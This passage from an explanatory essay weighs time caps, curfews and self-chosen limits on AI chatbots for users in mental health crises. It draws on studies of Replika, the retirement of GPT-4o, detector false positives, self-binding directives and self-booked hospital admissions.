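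The notice may also hurt. Some people who get comfort from a chatbot are already sad that it isn't human. Laestadius says that reminding an isolated person that the one thing that makes them feel supported isn't human could make them feel even more alone. Campos-Castillo raises the graver possibility that someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot in its own. She notes that a young person who died by suicide expressed that wish in a final message.

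That one message can't show that a reminder has ever contributed to a death, and the paper presents an argument rather than trial results. Its authors accept that reminders may help in some contexts and want research on when to send or withhold them. Someone starting to believe that a chatbot is a conscious spirit might benefit from being told plainly that it is software, although the people in the delusional-spiral logs often kept believing in their chatbots over thousands of messages.

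This criticism applies more to New York's notice than to a simple suggestion to take a break. California's SB 243 combines that suggestion with a statement that the chatbot is not human. A company could test the two messages separately by showing each one alone to a different group of users and comparing how the groups feel and how soon they stop chatting.

### Ending a conversation abruptly

Time caps and curfews risk leaving someone without a reply in the middle of a crisis. Chatbots already do something similar when they refuse to continue after a user mentions suicide. Morrin and colleagues compare this to a psychotherapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. They cite evidence on therapy that ends too early, as well as research linking better progress in therapy with repairing a strained relationship between patient and therapist. A chatbot cannot attempt that kind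 of repair while it isn't replying.

A cap depends only on the clock, whereas a refusal follows from what the user has just said, so a person who has finally admitted to suicidal thoughts may feel punished for it. Dr Perman's way of ending appointments relies on the same difference. The ending might feel less like a rejection if the user chose the limit earlier in the day and got a warning 15 minutes before it.

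A time cap could still end a conversation at 02:00, two minutes after someone wrote that they want to die. Suspending the cap when a user seems to be in danger could prevent this, but some users would then learn that mentioning suicide keeps the chatbot open. The 24-hour rule for DBT coaching calls addresses a similar worry. Therapists can apply that rule with some judgement because they know the patient, whereas a chatbot would have to decide from the text alone.

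A less risky design would limit open-ended conversation but keep a route to help available. Once a cap or curfew took effect, the chatbot could still give the number of a crisis line, help the user contact a friend, or guide them through a short breathing exercise, but it would decline to go back over, for example, an argument with their mother. Adam's Law requires a similar route to help for children. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. But none of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents contacted a helpline, so a phone number alone might not be enough for someone who wanted to keep talking to the chatbot.

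Morrin and colleagues warn that users may find frequent safety measures intrusive or rigid and stop using a service because of them. That would be good if the person then went to bed, but bad if they moved to a companion app that had weaker safeguards and often sent messages asking them to stay.

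## User autonomy and who should set the limits

Many people would say that an adult is entitled to leave a service because its limits are intrusive. Autonomy is a person's ability to run their own life according to their own values. Interfering with an adult's choice for that adult's own good is called paternalism, and philosophers distinguish a soft kind from a hard kind.

Soft paternalism is interfering with a choice only when it isn't fully the person's own, perhaps because they are misinformed or too ill to decide. Hard paternalism is overriding a choice the person understands and means. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step onto a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Stopping a man who knows the danger and wants to cross anyway would be hard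 paternalism.

Doctors and courts usually ask whether a person has decision-making capacity. In England and Wales, that means the person can understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to weigh it up, and communicate a decision. A person can have capacity and still decide unwisely. Capacity applies to one decision at one time, as the St George's case shows. According to Shah and Morrin, the patient lacked capacity to consent to admission because he had little insight into his illness. Later, a private unit judged that he had capacity to refuse olanzapine and stopped it, although his refusal went against medical advice. Between the two hospital stays he kept to the restriction on chatbots at home, by then with his consent.

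### The argument for limits

The argument for imposing limits has three premises.

1. A mental health crisis can impair a person's capacity to stop.
2. Carrying on can do grave harm.
3. The restriction is small.

If all three hold, closing a chatbot at night resembles pulling Mill's man off the bridge. But each premise is open to objection.

People who find it hard to stop a conversation can still be capable of deciding whether to continue. People stay up too late with novels and television without being judged to lack capacity. A woman with suicidal thoughts may understand that she will be exhausted tomorrow and decide that she needs the conversation more than sleep. Supporters of limits can reply that mania is different because it changes a person's judgement. Someone who feels no need for sleep does not see losing it as a reason to stop talking.

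That reply is weaker early in an episode. If Wehr and colleagues are right that mania and lost sleep worsen each other, a limit would help most in the first few nights, when the person probably still has capacity. Soft paternalism justifies a limit more easily once the person clearly lacks capacity, but by then the limit is less likely to help, because the cycle may continue with or without the chatbot.

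The objection to the second premise is that grave harm may be improbable. A manic episode can cost someone a job, a marriage or their life, but nobody knows how often late-night chatbot use contributes to one. Supporters can answer that a small chance of disaster justifies a light precaution, as it does with seat belts. But closing also carries a small chance of disaster, because a suicidal person may get no reply. Weighing the two risks requires estimates of how likely each is, not just the gravity of one.

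As for the third premise, how restrictive the limit is depends on what the person uses the chatbot for. A supporter might say that shops close at night without violating anybody's autonomy, and that the user can come back at seven. This is a good reply when one company chooses its own hours and customers can go elsewhere, but it is less convincing when a law closes every chatbot at once or when the user is attached to a particular chatbot.

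### What happened when people lost access

Several companies have already taken away something their users relied on. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika then removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide, and companions that had previously flirted back now answered, "let's change the subject".

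*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the change. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%), and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks after the regulator's order, the company let established users return to their old companions.

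The fivefold rise in mental health posts is based on small numbers, and people who were upset had more reason to post than others. Replika's users could also still reach their companions at any hour, but the companions had begun to reject them, which is more like a break-up than a loss of access at night.

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, then brought it back within days after users protested. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from 381 accounts on X. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some users were angry about losing the choice itself. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 52% made demands about rights, compared with about 15% of the others. Only 31 posts described the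 change that way, so the 52% figure is rough, but it suggests that people may object to how a limit is imposed as well as to what they lose.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which for a service of ChatGPT's size could be several hundred thousand people. The announcement also described "treating adults like adults" as a principle for future versions. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) found that users who objected to the removal also discussed the length of the notice, the pace of the retirement and whether the replacements were ready. Their posts show how they felt about the loss, but not whether they became ill or how they slept.

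No one seems to have published measurements of how teenagers fared after Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that young people could easily sign up with a false age, so some may have kept access to these chats.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) studied 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbots that a language model had judged likely to come from teenagers. One user said an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others accepted sensible limits for younger users and a ban on sexual material, but did not want to lose the comfort and creative play. Some posts support limits. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people to use a chatbot almost every day. Another had a panic attack after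 waking up to find the site down, which suggests both a harmful dependence and a danger in suddenly cutting off access.

Companies may be able to soften the loss. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Among those who imagined their companion turning cold, mourning averaged 50.6 on a 100-point scale, but 39.0 if they could return to the old version. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) cites research in which people felt less loss when they were warned that a conversation with an AI would end, particularly if they were strongly attached.

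With a nightly closing time, users would know the hour in advance and find the same chatbot in the morning. The reactions to Replika and GPT-4o therefore probably overstate how much a curfew would hurt most people, and are a better guide to the effects of a permanent ban. But the chatbot's return in the morning would not help someone who is in danger during the night.

### Four people at one in the morning

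The three premises give different results for different users, even if all of them are typing at the same hour.

An accountant is using a chatbot late at night to finish a tax return due at nine the next morning. She is healthy, knows what time it is and will be tired tomorrow. Cutting off her access would be hard paternalism, and she could lose a client. A reminder she can dismiss or a limit she has set herself leaves the decision with her.

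A night limit on companion chatbots needs less justification for a 14-year-old than for an adult, because children's judgement is still developing and adults already set their bedtimes without waiting for a crisis. A parent is usually better placed than a company to choose the hour. However, some teenagers turn to a chatbot because of what is happening at home, and teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study valued support they could get without asking permission. A night limit on open-ended chat that still lets the child reach help is easier to defend than a ban at all hours, and it could loosen as the child approaches 18.

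The case for a limit is strongest for the man with bipolar disorder who has slept three hours a night since Monday and is planning a company, because his judgement may be slipping and losing more sleep could do lasting damage. He would also be the most likely of the four to object, and a chatbot company has no reliable way to tell him from an excited founder who is well. His partner might be able to tell the difference, and he might have been able to explain it himself if someone had asked him a month earlier.

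For a suicidal woman with nobody else awake, the argument may instead support keeping the chatbot available. She may have full capacity to decide for herself, and the gravity of the possible harm is a reason to answer her. Closing the chatbot overnight could harm her more than any of the others. Limiting only open-ended conversation would suit her better than a curfew, because she could still reach help but might not spend the night going over her reasons for despair.

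A midnight curfew for everyone would clearly be unfair to the accountant and might endanger the suicidal woman. But leaving every decision to the user at that moment would do little to help the man who is becoming manic.

### Limits for everyone or for flagged users

One response is to restrict only the users whom a detector flags as being at risk, but false positives are a problem here, as they are in OpenAI's counts of users in crisis. Suppose that 0.07% of a million users, OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania, are psychotic or manic. That makes 700 people. A hypothetical detector with 90% sensitivity would flag 630 of them. If it also had 99% specificity, it would wrongly flag 1% of the other 999,300 users, or about 9,990 people. Only about one flagged user in 17 would be psychotic or manic.

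| Rule, applied to a million users | Psychotic or manic users it covers | Other users it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for everyone | 700 | 999,300 |
| Limits for flagged users, 99% specificity | 630 | About 9,990 |
| Limits for flagged users, 99.95% specificity | 630 | About 500 |

Limiting everyone's use would cover a hundred times as many unaffected people as limiting only the users flagged by the 99% detector. But a curfew would make no difference to most of them because they would be asleep. It would also treat all users alike, and nobody would have to learn that software had classed them as possibly psychotic. Flagging leaves most users unrestricted but is hard on those it wrongly flags. In this example, it would also miss 70 people who are ill.

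If the detector ran every week and each week's errors were independent, a healthy user would have about a 41% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. In practice the errors would probably cluster in the same people, so fewer users would be flagged, but some would be flagged repeatedly. A nurse who works nights, or a novelist writing about a man who thinks he is a prophet, might be locked out of the chatbot month after month.

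A real attempt at detection did far worse than the hypothetical one. Sehgal and colleagues trained a model to identify, from participants' language, which of their 766 ChatGPT users had at least moderate symptoms of depression. It caught about 95 of the 195 who did (48.7%) and wrongly flagged about 180 others, so 34.1% of its flags were correct. Picking people at random would have been right about 25% of the time. Depression may be harder to spot in text than mania or an explicit mention of suicide, but Sehgal and colleagues conclude that the results are too weak to justify silently screening people's private histories.

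Even an accurate detector would have to read what people write in confidence. Someone who knows that mentioning a sleepless night may close the chatbot has a reason not to mention it, and the chatbot then can't respond by suggesting rest. Checking ages raises similar concerns. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study abandoned a platform that asked for a face check, fearing that hackers might get the information or that someone might identify them. A curfew for all adults would require neither messages nor face checks, because it depends only on the time of day.

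The harm from a false flag also depends on how the chatbot responds. A detector that is right once in 17 times may be good enough if the chatbot only asks whether the user has slept, because a mistake is then a small nuisance. The same detector would do considerable harm if it locked users out, and anyone wrongly restricted would need a quick way to appeal to a human at any hour. Sehgal and colleagues suggest even lighter responses, such as an optional summary of recurring themes, or a pointer to help when someone discloses much more than usual.

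Clinicians can also ask patients about their AI use. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) proposes interview questions about how and why a patient uses AI, how attached they are to it, whether it affects their beliefs or safety, and how it affects their daily life. The framework is a conversation guide, not a screening test, and nobody has validated it yet. A psychiatrist who learns that a patient talks to a chatbot until four in the morning can agree on a limit with that patient, which avoids both secret monitoring and a rule for everyone. This approach doesn't help people who have no psychiatrist.

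### Choosing a limit while well

Self-binding means making a choice while well that restricts one's own options during a later crisis. In Homer's *Odyssey*, for example, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any pleas for release, so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In psychiatry, a self-binding directive lets patients consent in advance to hospital admission or treatment that they may refuse when ill. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team both sign the directive, and that the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives.

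In a 2017 survey, 77% of 932 respondents with bipolar disorder thought a self-binding statement was a good idea. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed the reasons given by 565 of them, of whom 463 were in favour, 37 were ambivalent and 65 were against.

Among those in favour, 89% wrote that illness distorts their thinking. One explained that they want to die only when depressed. Another had given mental health staff permission to detain them if necessary and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." On this view, a directive protects autonomy because it puts a person's settled wishes ahead of those the illness produces.

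Of the 65 opponents, 40% argued that their thinking during an episode is still valid. One described being happy and productive when manic, and far more destructive when depressed, but doubted that a psychiatrist would believe this. Half of the opponents had practical worries, such as that a plan might be out of date by the time it came into force. Twelve people across all three groups worried that staff might act on a directive before the patient had lost capacity. One respondent feared how a controlling family might use a directive.

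The survey probably overstates support somewhat. Only about 6% of those invited completed it, and the question opened with the statement that some people think self-binding is a good idea. The question was also about treatment, and many who would bind themselves to hospital treatment might not want an app to close at night. But a closed app is a much lighter restriction than detention, so some who reject directives might accept it.

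A chatbot setting could borrow from these directives. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder, while she is well, sets her chatbot to close from 23:30 to 07:00. Cancelling the setting takes 48 hours, which gives an impulse time to pass but still lets her change her mind. During closed hours, the chatbot will still help her contact a person or emergency services. The setting lapses after six months unless she renews it, so that it doesn't go out of date.

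Because the setting applies every night, nobody has to judge whether she has capacity on a given night. That avoids the main difficulty with psychiatric directives, but the setting still restricts her on nights when she is well and has a good reason to be up. She could choose a narrower rule based on her own warning signs. For example, if she writes after 02:00 on three nights in a row, the chatbot could close at 22:00 for the next two weeks and offer to message her sister.

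Automatic detection would also work better among people who have volunteered for it. If 1,000 people with bipolar disorder opted in and 20 of them were becoming manic in a given week, the detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 18 of them and about ten others. Nearly two flags in three would be correct, compared with one in 17 among all users. The volunteers would also have agreed to let the software read their messages.

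Self-binding can't help people who don't know they are at risk. Most of the Tennessee patients whose psychosis worsened with chatbot use were in their first episode, so they would have had little reason to choose such a setting. Self-binding also fails if the person opens another chatbot, though a man who must install a new app and explain his business plan from the beginning at least has a moment to reconsider. A relative could also pressure someone into choosing the setting, which is a good reason to let the user cancel it without anyone else's permission.

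### Hospital beds that patients book themselves

Psychiatric hospitals have tried another way of combining limits with patient control. Normally a doctor decides who gets a bed. *What are the effects of implementing patient-controlled admissions in inpatient care?* calls this the gate-keeper model. Under self-booked admission, patients with a contract decide when to come in and can stay for a few days at most. Staff may not challenge the decision, according to *From safety to agency* (2026). *More than just a bed* describes a Norwegian version in which people came for one to five days, often to rest, restore a regular sleep pattern or have some company.

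Westling, Daukantaitė and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Brief Admission to Hospital by Self-referral for Individuals Who Self-harm*, tested the idea in Sweden with 125 adults at risk of suicide. They randomly assigned 63 to a contract plus usual care and 62 to usual care alone. Patients with a contract could book themselves into hospital for up to three nights in a row, three times a month. They brought their own medication and could talk to ward staff once or twice a day. Nobody could extend a stay, however the patient felt.

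The contracts did not reduce time in hospital. In the six months before the trial, patients in the contract group averaged 60 days in hospital and those in the comparison group 52. By the second half of the trial year, both groups averaged about 30. Without the comparison group, the contracts would have appeared to halve hospital use. *Patient-initiated brief admission* (Hagsäter, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2025) found a marked fall in hospital use among 38 Swedish patients after they signed contracts, but had no comparison group.

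The results are more useful on whether people overuse help they can summon without permission. The Swedish contracts allowed up to 54 nights in six months, but patients used an average of about ten days in the first six months and six in the second. In a smaller Norwegian trial, summarised by Westling and colleagues, people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder who received contracts had somewhat more admissions than the comparison group but did not spend significantly more days in hospital. A Danish study without random assignment was less favourable, since the patients without contracts used less inpatient care and less medication.

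The Swedish trial did not find that self-booking made patients less safe, though it was too small to rule out a rare harm. Nine patients had 21 adverse events during self-booked stays, about half of them minor self-harm. Three participants died by suicide during the trial, but none of them had yet been able to book a stay. Patients with a contract improved more than the others in getting around outside the home, but the groups did not differ on the other five measures of daily functioning, so this result may have been due to chance.

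A chatbot with closing hours could offer something similar. The woman who set hers to close at 23:30 might be allowed to open it for 20 minutes at three in the morning, without giving a reason, on up to three nights in a row. She would not have to mention suicide to get an answer, so the rule would not reward her for mentioning it. If she were becoming manic, she could talk for at most an hour after closing time over the three nights, and opening it repeatedly might prompt her to call her doctor.

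Nobody has tested such a design. The Swedish patients in the hospital trials all had regular outpatient care, and after their three nights they could still go to an emergency department or ask a doctor to admit them. But a chatbot user on the fourth night may have no other source of help, so the designers would have to decide what the chatbot should do then.
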